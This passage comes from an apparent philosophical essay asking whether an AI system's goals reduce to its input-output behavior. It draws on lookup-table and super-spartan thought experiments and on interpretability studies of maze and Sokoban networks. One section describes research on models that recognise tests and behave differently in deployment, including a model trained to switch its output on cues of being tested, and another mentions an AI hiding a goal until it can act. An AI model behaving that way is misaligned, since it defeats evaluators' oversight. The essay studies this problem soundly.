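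A test that retrains the system therefore depends on features of its weights that the original function doesn't determine. If "wants reward" means "would have a large grader gap after this training", it may be true of only one of two behavioral twins. We could restore the reduction by treating the network and its training procedure as a single system, with the training documents as inputs, but the two tiny networks would then no longer be twins. A grader gap measured with prompts alone would depend only on the original function, although the model might detect that the prompts are contrived.

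### Systems that behave differently when tested

More generally, tests may fail to show whether a model is aligned if the model can recognize them. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) defines "normative indistinguishability" as the case where different hypotheses about a system's alignment predict the same results in every test the evaluator runs. The theorem assumes that the evaluator sees only a finite set of interactions, that the system can respond to signs that it is being tested, and that two such hypotheses disagree about interactions outside the tests. Under these assumptions, none of the evaluator's tests can determine which of the two hypotheses is true.

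If two policies give each action the same probability at every point in the tests, they also give every possible test record the same probability, so the record can't favor either. This proof depends mostly on the assumption that two different hypotheses about the system's goals can predict policies that match in this way.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with agents that have to cross a grid containing deadly lava. In the tests, blue guardrails always mark the safe route. In deployment, they are there only half the time. One agent always avoids the lava. The other takes the safe route if it sees enough guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. Over 100,000 simulated episodes per condition, they failed at these rates:

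| Agent | Failures in tests | Failures in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Avoids lava when it sees guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

More tests with guardrails would not have helped, but a few without them would have exposed the second agent. Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how differently a system can behave in tests and in deployment:

V ≤ √(2I),

where V is the largest possible difference in the probability of any set of actions, and I is the information that the system's observations give it about whether it is being tested. If tests and deployment look exactly the same to the system, I is zero and so is V. If guardrails are always present in tests and present half the time in deployment, I is about 0.22 (in natural units) and V can be at most 0.66. An agent that takes the shortcut whenever the guardrails are missing has a V of 0.5. So evaluators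 can make tests more informative by making them harder to recognize.

In a further experiment, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to output one label when its instructions indicated a test and another when they indicated deployment. With the exact instructions used in training, the model chose the right label every time. When Santos-Grueiro reworded them, it chose the right label in only 15.9% of cases and produced neither label in about two thirds. The experiment shows that a model can learn to switch its output between testing and deployment, but this model depended so much on particular wording that varying the instructions would probably have revealed something odd.

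Santos-Grueiro argues that evaluators need information beyond inputs and outputs to get around the theorem. That may well be right in practice, since evidence from inside a model might reveal that it responds to signs of a test. But the theorem limits only what finite tests can show, so it doesn't rule out that the complete input-output function determines the system's goal. The two agents in the grid have different input-output functions, and anyone who knew what each does when the guardrails are missing could tell them apart. The two accounts of the CoinRun agent, by contrast, predict the same behavior on every possible level.

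## Comparing systems that behave alike and work differently

Any definition of a goal that uses only a system's policy assigns the same goals to behavioral twins, but this doesn't show that the twins want the same things. We could test whether they do by considering pairs such as the copying mouse and the planning mouse, but few people have firm opinions about what either mouse wants. Philosophers have come up with more extreme pairs, in which one system clearly has a mind and the other seems clearly to lack one.

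### The lookup-table machine

The best-known example is one Block uses against the Turing test in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. In this test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Block first improves the test on the behaviorist's behalf. Judges are easy to fool, so instead of relying on their opinion, he counts a system as intelligent if it can respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including remarks nobody happens to make.

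He then describes a machine that has this capacity. Only finitely many conversations fit into an hour of typing. A huge team of programmers lists every one in which one party's contributions make sense, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the interrogator answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. A smaller version stores a branching tree with only one reply to each thing the interrogator might type.

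Block says this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. He concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism.

Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. But he adds that the machine would be just as unintelligent if its tapes had come together by accident, so the basic problem is that its processing is so simple, not that it borrows. He would count Martians as intelligent even if their minds worked very differently from ours. He concludes only that at least one way of producing the right behavior doesn't count as intelligent.

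The same method could control a whole body. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar imagines surgeons replacing someone's brain with a computer that runs an enormous set of spreadsheets. At each moment, the computer looks up the current state of the sense organs in the first column of the open sheet. The second column gives the signal to send to the muscles, and the third gives the number of the sheet to open next. The body behaves exactly as it would have with its original brain, including going to the fridge when it has had no lunch.

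### From intelligence to goals

Block's conclusion is about intelligence, by which he means having thought or reason. He says in a note that his machine has no mental states at all, but a lack of intelligence doesn't by itself imply a lack of goals. A mouse can want cheese without being able to hold a conversation. To conclude that the machine has no goals because it lacks intelligence, we need a premise about what wanting requires.

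Suppose a mouse makes ten choices in a row, and each time the cheese may be on either side. A table with a row for every history of cheese positions has 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 rows, and in each row the listed step is toward the side where the cheese is now. The planning mouse takes the same 2,046 steps by applying one scoring rule. If we reverse the sign of that rule, the planning mouse avoids cheese in every history. To make the table mouse do the same, we would have to edit all 2,046 rows, because each row sets the step for only one history.

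Someone who thinks a want has to be a single state behind many different actions can say that the planning mouse has one and the table mouse doesn't. But Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate that wanting means reliably steering toward an outcome, and in that sense both mice want cheese. So the table mouse is a counterexample to a behavioral definition of wanting only for someone who already expects a want to have a certain kind of cause. The intuition that the table is stupid is much stronger than the intuition that the table mouse doesn't want cheese.

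Block built the table to refute behaviorism about intelligence. He thought Chisholm and Geach's objection was already decisive against behaviorism about desire, as were examples of perfect actors, who hide a mental state they have or fake one they lack. Those arguments don't work as well for intelligence, because it is hard to see how anyone could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being intelligent.

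### Super-spartans

*Brains and Behavior* (Putnam, 1965) describes the most famous perfect actors. Putnam's super-spartans feel pain and dislike it as we do, but they have trained themselves never to wince or scream, and they mention their pain only in a pleasant, even voice. After millions of years, their children are born with the same convictions about hiding pain, so not even the young show it. Putnam then describes "super-super-spartans", who won't even admit to being in pain and pretend not to know the word. If this story is coherent, the fact that someone is in pain doesn't entail anything about how they behave.

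The story rests on a point about causes. Before doctors knew that a virus caused polio, they identified the disease by its symptoms. Once they had found the virus, they decided that some patients with all the symptoms had never had polio. Putnam argues that "polio" had always meant whatever normally causes those symptoms, so the doctors were not changing the word's meaning. Similarly, he thinks pain is what normally causes people to wince and cry out, and a cause can exist without its usual effects.

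The same approach seems to work for wants. A spartan mouse might crave cheese and be ashamed to show it. Suppose an ordinary piece of cheese is worth 1 to this mouse and keeping its craving secret is worth 10. It always steps away from ordinary cheese, just like a mouse that dislikes cheese. But if we offer a piece worth 20, the spartan mouse takes it and the other mouse doesn't. The two mice behave alike on every input only if secrecy is worth more to the spartan mouse than anything an input could offer.

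Putnam's super-spartans, too, may well have different input-output functions from people who feel no pain. He imagines converting a super-spartan to our way of thinking, after which the convert winces like anyone else, and a conversion is a series of inputs. *Spartans, strawmen, and symptoms* defends behaviorism along these lines. It argues that behaviorists seldom claimed that everyone in pain moans and groans, and that most claimed only that a person's state of mind makes some discoverable difference to how they are disposed to behave.

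To rule out this reply, we have to stipulate that no argument, bribe or threat would ever make the super-super-spartans show their pain. The example is still convincing for pain, because they would still feel it. A want that nothing could ever bring out is harder to make sense of, since it's unclear what would make it a want rather than an idle thought. The spartan mouse might still plan in secret how to get the cheese, and an internalist could point to those plans. Putnam suggests that if scientists learned to decode brain waves into people's unspoken thoughts, they could read the super-super-spartans' complaints. But the brain waves would be evidence of what goes on inside, and the reduction test considers only behavior.

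An AI system that hides a goal until it has a chance to act on it already has a different input-output function from a system without the goal, so the two are not an example of systems that behave alike and work differently.

### Does the table really behave the same way?

The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), argues that Block misdiagnoses his own example. He holds that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behavior, not its inner processes, so the example supports some version of behaviorism. Ben-Yami agrees with Ludwig Wittgenstein that, as far as psychology is concerned, there could be chaos inside.

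The machine differs from a person in that it has no information about today's news and runs out of replies after an hour. Block replies that Robinson Crusoe didn't know the news either, and that no person could pass a test lasting five hundred years. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out another difference. Aunt Bertha, whom the machine imitates, would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so a judge could catch a machine that answers both at the same speed. He proposes storing a time with every character of every reply.

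If Ben-Yami is right about the conversation machine, it isn't a behavioral twin of a person, and we learn nothing about reduction from it. But we can make an exact twin of a neural network. A language model with fixed weights accepts inputs up to some maximum length, so we can list every possible input with the probabilities the model assigns to the next token. The resulting table computes the same function as the model. Because the model and the table behave identically, a behaviorist has to say that both have a given goal or that neither does.

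### The size of the table

Nobody could build this table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of inputs that are exactly 100 tokens long is

50,000¹⁰⁰ = 5¹⁰⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 8 × 10⁴⁶⁹,

or about 10⁴⁷⁰. Shorter inputs add only about one part in 50,000. Nearly all of the entries are gibberish, but the model has an output for gibberish too, so the table needs one as well. Block considered the same objection with a rough estimate of his own. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations.

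Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, compares such numbers with the universe's storage capacity. The part of the universe that could affect us could store fewer than 10²⁰⁰ bits, even with one bit in every region of the smallest size that physics recognizes. A table that large can cover about log₂ 10²⁰⁰ ≈ 670 bits of conversation. English carries roughly one bit per character, so this is about 140 words, or less than a minute of talk. Block had suggested that his tapes might fit inside a head if matter were infinitely divisible. Shieber replies that a region's surface area limits how much information it can hold, however finely matter divides.

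A larger table also takes longer to search, because signals have to cross it. Shieber accounts for this delay in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) and calculates that a memorizing machine could keep up a conversation for at most about 27 seconds, or about 18 using the limit based on surface area.

But a judge sees only a few conversations, and a small table might happen to contain just those. Shieber answers that if a system would respond sensibly in fewer than half of all possible conversations, the probability that it does so in more than three quarters of *k* randomly chosen ones is less than e^(−k/16). That is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. So behavior alone can give us overwhelming evidence for a claim about mechanism, in this case that a system isn't a lookup table.

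### Why impossibility in practice doesn't save a definition

Shieber accepts that the machine is conceivable, and that passing the test therefore doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. Block thinks this is enough to reject the test as a definition of intelligence, because a definition should cover every possible case. If a definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, we could reject it without having a better one, even if nobody made paper clips anymore.

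This reply works only against someone offering a definition. McDermott reports Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot's response that Turing needed his claim about thinking machines to be true only in the actual world. An engineer might likewise be satisfied with a condition on behavior that gives the right answer for every system anyone could build. For this purpose, we can limit the reduction test to systems below a certain size. That limit excludes Block's giant table but not the copying mouse and the planning mouse, which are both tiny, so the size objection doesn't rule out twins in general.

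Another option is to define a system as intelligent if it responds sensibly without needing resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Dennett told Block that he favored a version of this. Block answers that this definition concedes his point, because it sets a condition on internal processing. He adds that people may not meet the condition if it rules out exponential growth altogether, since our brains may only put off that growth for long enough, but that some version of the table may meet it if putting off the growth is sufficient.

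One variant remains extensional. It measures the size of the smallest program that computes the same function, rather than the size of the particular program being judged. That size depends only on the function, so the table and the compact network get the same score. But the table then qualifies as intelligent, because a much smaller program could compute the same function.

### A planner compiled into a table

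McDermott denies that we can dismiss the table so easily. Suppose scientists had a working computational model of a human mind. A compiler, a program that rewrites other programs, could in principle work out all the model's replies in advance and store them in a table. No team of writers would be involved, so there would be nobody else to credit with the intelligence. McDermott argues that we should grant the resulting program whatever mental states we would grant the original. He thinks people miss this because they look at the simple lookup procedure and forget the table.

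When the cheese is on the left, the planning mouse's model predicts +1 for a step left and −1 for a step right, so such a compiler stores "left". When the cheese is on the right, it stores "right". It can then delete the model and the scoring rule, because nothing uses them anymore. The resulting mouse works just like the copying mouse. If the planning mouse wanted cheese, then either the compiled mouse still wants it, even though everything that represented cheese as good has been deleted, or the compiler removed the want without changing any of the mouse's moves.

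Neither answer is comfortable, but I don't think the example forces us to accept the first. A compiler preserves what its designer built it to preserve, which is normally the outputs. It doesn't preserve running time or what would happen if someone edited the program. McDermott's rule that optimization preserves mental states holds if mental states depend only on outputs, but that is the point in dispute. He does show that the table's simplicity is not a decisive reason to deny that it has a mind, since a great deal of planning may have gone into it.

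Pelczar goes further and identifies beliefs and other cognitive properties with the input-output properties of a brain, whatever its internal wiring. Unlike behaviorists, Pelczar considers the inputs and outputs at the brain's surface, where it meets the nerves, rather than those of the whole body. On this view, two people whose bodies have the same dispositions could still differ in what they think.

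### Behavior or structure?

AI safety researchers have had much the same argument about goals. On the Alignment Forum, a website for technical work on AI safety, Adam Shimi argued that goal-directedness should depend only on a system's complete behavior. Researchers want to know whether powerful AI systems will be goal-directed and whether less goal-directed systems would be safer. Because safety and performance depend on what a system does, Shimi concluded that the property used to predict them should too. Two systems that always behave the same way would then be equally goal-directed, even if one contains a giant table and the other a little man. Shimi accepted that in practice researchers have to look inside a system to work out how it would behave, and therefore how goal-directed it is.

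Commenters pointed out a gap in the argument. We can write it as a chain:

goals and abilities → behavior → safety.

Safety depends only on behavior, but it doesn't follow that goals do, because goals help cause behavior and different goals could produce the same behavior. One commenter compared goals to anger. Knowing that people are angry helps predict whether they will hit someone, but two equally angry people can differ in how dangerous they are, for instance because one is tired and goes to bed. Shimi agreed that the argument from safety probably failed as stated, but still wanted to assign the same degree of goal-directedness to systems that behave the same way.

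Another objection was that we also need the concept of a goal for people, because aligning an AI means getting it to do what people want. It is less obvious that what people want is just a pattern in their behavior. A commenter also cited Armstrong's result, but the normative assumption it requires need not be about mechanism.

One critic thought that two generally intelligent systems with the same behavior and very different thinking are so unlike anything we will meet that they shouldn't shape our concepts. The critic compared this to building a rocket, which doesn't require a concept of length that works at the speed of light. The objection is fair for giant lookup tables but weaker for small systems, because engineers produce a program that behaves identically and works differently whenever they optimize one without changing its outputs.

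In *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, Shimi called the earlier posts confused and denied being a behaviorist. Shimi instead argued that we need to better understand the range of behaviors that goal-directed systems show. This would be useful even to someone who preferred a structural definition, because a structure also constrains behavior. When a commenter asked about a system that could imitate any behavior in order to deceive, Shimi answered that the system would eventually have to act on its goal to achieve it.

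*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* proposes keeping both notions and separates them with an analogy from computer science. A finite automaton reads a string of symbols one at a time and accepts or rejects it. In a deterministic automaton, each symbol leads from the current state to exactly one next state. A nondeterministic automaton may have several possible next states, and it accepts the string if any series of choices ends in an accepting state. For every nondeterministic automaton, there is a deterministic one that accepts exactly the same strings, so nondeterminism isn't a property of the input-output function.

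Two systems that behave alike can differ greatly in size. Suppose an automaton must accept a string of L's and R's exactly when the tenth symbol from the end is L. A nondeterministic automaton can guess that an L is the tenth symbol from the end and then count nine more symbols, which takes 11 states. A deterministic automaton has to store the last ten symbols, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states.

"Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness" therefore calls a machine behaviorally nondeterministic if its input-output function is simpler to describe that way, and mechanistically nondeterministic if its transitions are actually nondeterministic. The 1,024-state machine is nondeterministic only in the behavioral sense. The paper likewise calls a system behaviorally goal-directed if attributing goals to it predicts its behavior better than other explanations do, and mechanistically goal-directed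 if its internals divide roughly into a goal and a process that optimizes for it. Only the behavioral notion is extensional, meaning that it depends on input-output behavior alone.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* conjectures that, when goals are complicated and environments varied, systems that are goal-directed in their behavior will also be goal-directed in their mechanism. It gives no proof, and it asks how much a collection of rules of thumb could achieve instead. Its example of different mechanisms with the same behavior is a maze solver that may use either good rules of thumb or a systematic search. A commenter objected that the two methods would match only in the mazes someone had tried, and that if they did match in every maze, the internal difference would be irrelevant.

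### Twins that come apart under training

Whether the internal difference matters depends on whether the system will change. The two tiny networks that both multiplied their input by 1 gave different outputs after one training step, and a short derivation shows why.

Each network computes f(x) = abx, so for input 1 and target 2 the loss, half the squared error, is

L = ½(ab − 2)².

Since ab = 1 at the start, the slopes of the loss are

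∂L/∂a = (ab − 2)b = −b and ∂L/∂b = (ab − 2)a = −a.

Gradient descent moves each weight against its slope by an amount proportional to the learning rate η, so the new weights are a + ηb and b + ηa. Their product is

(a + ηb)(b + ηa) = 1 + η(a² + b²) + η².

The original function fixes the product ab, but it doesn't fix a² + b², which can be any number from 2 upward. With η = 0.01, the result is:

| Weights before | a² + b² | Weights after | Function after |
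|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1.01 and 1.01 | 1.0201x |
| 10 and 0.1 | 100.01 | 10.001 and 0.2 | 2.0002x |

The result also depends on the training rule. If the rule moved every weight by 0.01 in the direction that reduces the loss, the products would be 1.0201 and 1.1011.

In this example the difference doesn't last. If training continues with the same example, the first network gets within 0.01 of the target after roughly 130 steps, and in the end both networks compute 2x. With two inputs, the twins can stay apart. Suppose a mouse's pull toward a door is

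abx₁ + cdx₂,

where x₁ is 1 if it smells cheese and x₂ is 1 if it hears a bell, and both are otherwise 0. One mouse starts with all four weights at 1. Its twin has a = 10 and b = 0.1, with c = d = 1. Each signal adds 1 to the pull in both mice. We now train them with smell and bell always together until the total pull is 4, again with a learning rate of 0.01. The first mouse ends up with a pull of 2 from each signal. The twin ends up with about 2.96 from the smell and 1.04 from the bell, because the pull from smell grows much faster during training. If we then ring the bell without any cheese, the first mouse feels almost twice the pull of its twin.

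Nobody would say that the mice wanted different things before this training just because their weights had different sizes. We don't usually say that people already want what they would come to want later. A person who would learn to love olives after a month in Greece doesn't want olives today. So if a claim about a network's goals is about the network with its weights fixed, the example is no objection to reducing that claim to behavior.

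But some claims about AI systems cover later training, such as the claim that a model would keep its present goals if its developer trained it on new tasks. Such a claim can be true of one twin and false of the other. To state it formally, we would need to specify the weights, the training data and the training rule as well as the function. Shimi's argument began from what researchers want to predict, and if they want to predict what a model will do after more training, its present input-output function isn't enough.

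## Adding a premise about mechanism

On the internalist reading, even a claim about what a model currently wants depends on more than its current input-output function. Anyone who holds this view needs a mechanism premise, which is an assumption about how the network computes its outputs. To be usable in a proof, the premise must specify what a system that wants X has to contain, precisely enough that someone could examine a network and find it missing.

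### What has to be inside

Fodor proposed in 1987 that a psychological theory posits beliefs and desires if it posits states that meet three conditions. The states have content, so they can be true or false, or satisfied or unsatisfied. They have causal powers, and the generalizations of everyday psychology, such as that people tend to do what they think will get them what they want, are largely true of them. The copying mouse does not meet these conditions if nothing in it represents getting cheese.

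In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that language agents meet all three conditions. A language agent is a program built around a language model that keeps its observations, plans and goals in text files. In a simulated town called Smallville, one agent's file included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent met every resident, invited them and asked what activities they would like. The sentence in the file has content because it is in English, and it has effects because the program feeds it to the language model. Anyone who reads it can also predict much of what the agent will do.

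Whether this goal is internal depends on where we draw the system's boundary. The file is inside the agent, but for the language model it is part of the prompt. If an operator replaces the party with a book club, that changes the agent's internal state but only the model's input. "The agent wants to hold a party" is then a claim about mechanism, while "the model pursues whatever goal is in the file" is a claim about an input-output function.

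Fodor's conditions are too strict for some goals that people readily attribute. In an example from Dennett, the designer of one chess program criticized a rival program for thinking it should get its queen out early. Nothing in the rival program stated this aim, which resulted from many other rules working together. Other internalist theories discussed by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are stricter still. Psychofunctionalism takes the roles of belief and desire from an empirical theory of human cognition, so it might exclude any AI built very differently from a brain. On the hedonic theory of desire, a system that can't feel pleasure can't want anything.

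Evan Hubinger and colleagues proposed a narrower condition in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. They say this depends on the system's internal structure, not its input-output behavior. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because it doesn't search for anything. Under this definition, the planning mouse is an optimizer and the copying mouse is not.

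Suppose a third mouse has learned to turn toward whichever side smells more strongly of cheese. It finds cheese in places it has never visited, and if someone moves the cheese, it finds it again. It applies this one habit at every step, without a model of its surroundings and without comparing plans. Most people would say it wants cheese, but it isn't an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. They were defining optimizers, not wants, so this is an objection only to using their definition to decide what a system wants.

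It is also unclear whether ordinary deep networks contain such searches. Xu and Rivera cite a 2016 finding that residual networks, a common design, behave like collections of short paths that training updates fairly independently. They suggest that such a network would have trouble with the long chains of reasoning that search requires.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* describes goals as controlling rational behavior and combining with other goals and with new knowledge. For example, someone who wants to run a marathon and also wants to avoid injury will train more gradually, and will start stretching after learning that it helps. The paper distinguishes goals from habits, which may not be rational, and from desires, which may never affect behavior.

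The paper's example of a rat shows why combining goals differs from combining behaviors. In one situation the rat wants a big cheese and a small blue one, and in another it wants the big cheese and a small pink one. It knows the best path for each. If it averages the two paths, it may walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. To get all three, it has to combine the goals and then work out a new path, which it couldn't do if it had stored only the two paths.

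In a footnote, the paper describes the two properties as features that motivate most formal accounts of goals, not as necessary and sufficient conditions. If they were a definition, they would exclude a mouse that pursues cheese cleverly but can't take on a second goal.

The philosopher David Chalmers takes another approach in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He wants researchers to describe AI systems in terms of attitudes to propositions, and ideally to keep a running log of them. A log for the planning mouse might include "believes that the cheese is on the left; wants to have the cheese." To write these entries, researchers would have to find out what an internal state's content is and whether the system believes that content or wants it to be true. The format doesn't exclude any system. We need a rule for recognizing desires before we can say whether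 the smell-following mouse's log should list a desire for cheese, and a strict rule would exclude the mouse again.

### A predicate for programs

One way to make the internalist claim exact is to require a part of the system that holds its target and that someone could reset. Let G be a set of possible targets. Program *m* wants X if it has an internal variable *v*, and a fixed code c(g) for each target *g* in G, such that

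1. *v* holds c(X) when nobody interferes, and
2. for every *g* in G, P(m reaches g when v is set to c(g)) ≥ (1 − δ) × (the highest probability with which any policy reaches g).

The second condition resembles Richens and colleagues' test of competence, except that the program is edited instead of being given an instruction. δ is the most that the edited program may fall short of the best possible performance.

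To apply this to the mouse, we need a second target. Put cheese on one side of the grid and a nut on the other, at random. The planning mouse and the copying mouse both step toward the cheese every time, so they are still behavioral twins. We then try to make each mouse go for the nut by fixing some part of it:

| Mouse | What we change | How often it gets the nut |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The food it is looking for, from cheese to nut | 100% |
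| Planning | The side it takes the cheese to be on, fixed at left | 50% |
| Copying | The signals from its eyes, fixed at "cheese on the left" | 50% |
| Smell-following | The wiring of its nose, from cheese to nuts | 100% |

The planning mouse satisfies the predicate because one of its variables holds the kind of food it is looking for, but the copying mouse has no such variable. Fixing the copying mouse's eye signals sends it to the same side every time, where it finds the nut in half the trials. If δ is below 0.5, the predicate is true only of the planning mouse and not of its twin, so the predicate isn't extensional.

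The smell-following mouse passes only if its wiring counts as a variable. But if wiring counts, the copying mouse passes too, since we could rewire its eyes to respond to nuts. So we have to decide which parts of a program are variables. A natural choice for a neural network is to count activations, which change with each input, but not weights. The smell-following mouse then doesn't count as wanting cheese, which is the same questionable exclusion as before.

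The code for each target also has to stay the same from one input to the next. Otherwise we could pick a new value in each situation to produce the step that leads to the nut, and we would be steering the mouse ourselves.

The choice of targets in G also matters. If G contains sides instead of foods, the copying mouse passes the second condition, because fixing its eye signals at "left" always sends it left. We can tell the two kinds of edit apart using the table: the planning mouse follows the nut from side to side after we change the food it is looking for, but keeps going to the same side after we change where it thinks the cheese is. Even an edit that makes it follow the nut has two explanations, though. The mouse may now want nuts, or it may now mistake nuts for cheese, so Geach and Chisholm's problem of separating beliefs from desires also arises inside the program.

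A program could also satisfy the predicate without doing any planning when it pursues its usual target. Suppose a mouse uses a planner for every food except cheese, which it pursues by a simple reflex. Its target variable normally holds "cheese", and setting the variable to any other food makes the mouse pursue that food, so it passes. We could require the same process to handle every target, but we would then need to define "the same process".

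### A network that looks for cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tried this kind of edit on a real network that looks for cheese. The network has 3.5 million parameters and is one of the maze networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5-by-5 area at the top right of the maze.

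Mini and colleagues first looked at the network's behavior in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the top right corner split. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Using three distances in the maze, they could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped to predict the choice even after they accounted for the number of steps needed to walk there. A mouse that only compared the lengths of routes would not use straight-line distance, so seeing cheese nearby may trigger the pursuit.

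About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the maze. Eleven channels had high activations where the cheese was. Mini and colleagues replaced the activations in these channels with ones from another maze. The network's most likely move at the split changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behavior mainly, but not entirely, through the position of the cheese.

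Mini and colleagues then set a single activation, out of 32,768 at that point in the network, to a high value. The network often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This comes close to the program-level predicate with places as targets, but it worked only for some places. In 13-by-13 mazes, the typical probability of each step on the direct path to the chosen square was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. At the higher rate, the network would complete a ten-step path without deviating less than 3% of the time, although it could still arrive indirectly. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that they didn't find.

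They call these channels goal representations. However, the edits seem more like changing where the planning mouse thinks the cheese is than changing what it is looking for. In another experiment, they subtracted the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. The network then pursued the cheese much less, and they report that it often behaved as if it didn't see the cheese. Adding the difference did not make the network pursue cheese more, though it should have if the difference represented how much the network wants cheese. The results fit better with an internal record of where the cheese is.

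### Decoding and use

A common way to look for such a record is to train a probe, a small model that predicts some fact from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that fact, but the network may not use it. For example, a copying mouse could have an extra part that records which side the cheese was on and isn't connected to anything else. A probe could read the record perfectly, but removing the part wouldn't change how the mouse moves.

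Even information that a system uses may not reveal its goal. A mouse that avoids cheese has to know where the cheese is, just like a mouse that wants it, so a probe would find the cheese's location recorded in both.

Both problems affect how to interpret Arghal and colleagues' study of GPT-OSS-20B. They gave the model grids as text, and it chose one move at a time toward a goal square. The grids ranged from 7-by-7 to 15-by-15 and from completely open to maze-like. The model made more mistakes in larger grids and in those with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When the model needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded every time.

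The model also picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, which is harder to reconcile with a single goal. In another test, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grids without a key (71.4% compared with 75.5%). Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned from its training data that keys usually mean progress in games. The behavioral results fit both a weak second goal of collecting keys and a single goal with a habit that sometimes interferes.

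They trained probes on the model's activations from just before it began its written reasoning and just after it finished. Before reasoning, a probe could identify what was in a given square about 75% of the time. It located the goal and the model's own position to within two squares of their true locations on average, even in the largest grids, but was worse at finding walls. After reasoning, accuracy fell to 60%.

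Information about the next move, by contrast, increased. A different probe predicted the move correctly 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% after, compared with 25% for random guessing. Before reasoning, the probe also predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. Arghal and colleagues conclude that reasoning shifts the model's activations from encoding a rough map and a longer plan toward encoding the next move.

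The probes might have computed some of this themselves. A simple linear probe identified only 39.1% of squares in 11-by-11 grids, while a probe with a hidden layer identified 75.7%. The more a probe can compute, the less its success shows about what the network had already computed. Arghal and colleagues checked this for the moves by comparing probes of different sizes. If the probes were solving the grids on their own, one would expect the largest to be consistently the best, but it was not.

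It is still uncertain whether the model uses the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues replaced the model's activations with ones from a grid where the goal or the model was in a different place. Replacing them in one layer, at the positions where the probes had been trained, had no effect on the model's moves. The moves changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the model gave its answer. Replacing everything at the text of the grid is nearly the same as showing the model another grid, so it reveals little about how the model represents its goal. They call these experiments preliminary and leave the causal question open.

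A failed edit doesn't show that the model doesn't use the information, since it may store copies in several layers. But without a successful edit, the decoded map doesn't satisfy the program-level predicate. The map also describes only where the goal square is, and the model would need much the same map if it were prompted to avoid that square.

### Plans in Sokoban

Better evidence of use comes from the puzzle game Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and can make a level unsolvable with one bad push. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that plays on an 8-by-8 board with four boxes. Its designers didn't give it a model of the game or a planning procedure, and it learned from 250 million moves.

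Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for each square of the board, from which direction the player would next enter the square, if at all, and in which direction the player would next push a box off it. Each probe had only 160 parameters. The probes did far better than similar ones given the board instead of the network's activations, so the network had already done most of the computation needed for these predictions.

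Together, the predictions for all the squares looked like a plan, with connected paths from boxes to targets. The network extended these paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In some levels, it first formed a direct route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one when the direct route turned out to be impossible. The decoded plans became more accurate when Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for the first five steps.

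They then edited the plans. They built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. To make the network take the long route, they added the probes' learned vectors to its activations. In effect, these vectors marked the short route as squares the player would never use and pointed the player toward the start of the long route. An edit counted as a success only if the network took the long route and still solved the level. For comparison, they also added random vectors of similar size.

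| Layer edited | Player takes the long path: probe vectors | Player takes the long path: random vectors | Box takes the long route: probe vectors | Box takes the long route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely, so an edit that changes behavior is weak evidence without a comparison to random edits. The probe vectors did much better in every case except when Bush and colleagues edited the box's route in the first layer, where the difference was smaller. This is strong evidence that the network uses the decoded plans to choose its moves. It also weakens the argument that deep networks are unlikely to learn anything like search. However, this network runs its layers three times per move, which allows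 more step-by-step computation than a single pass would.

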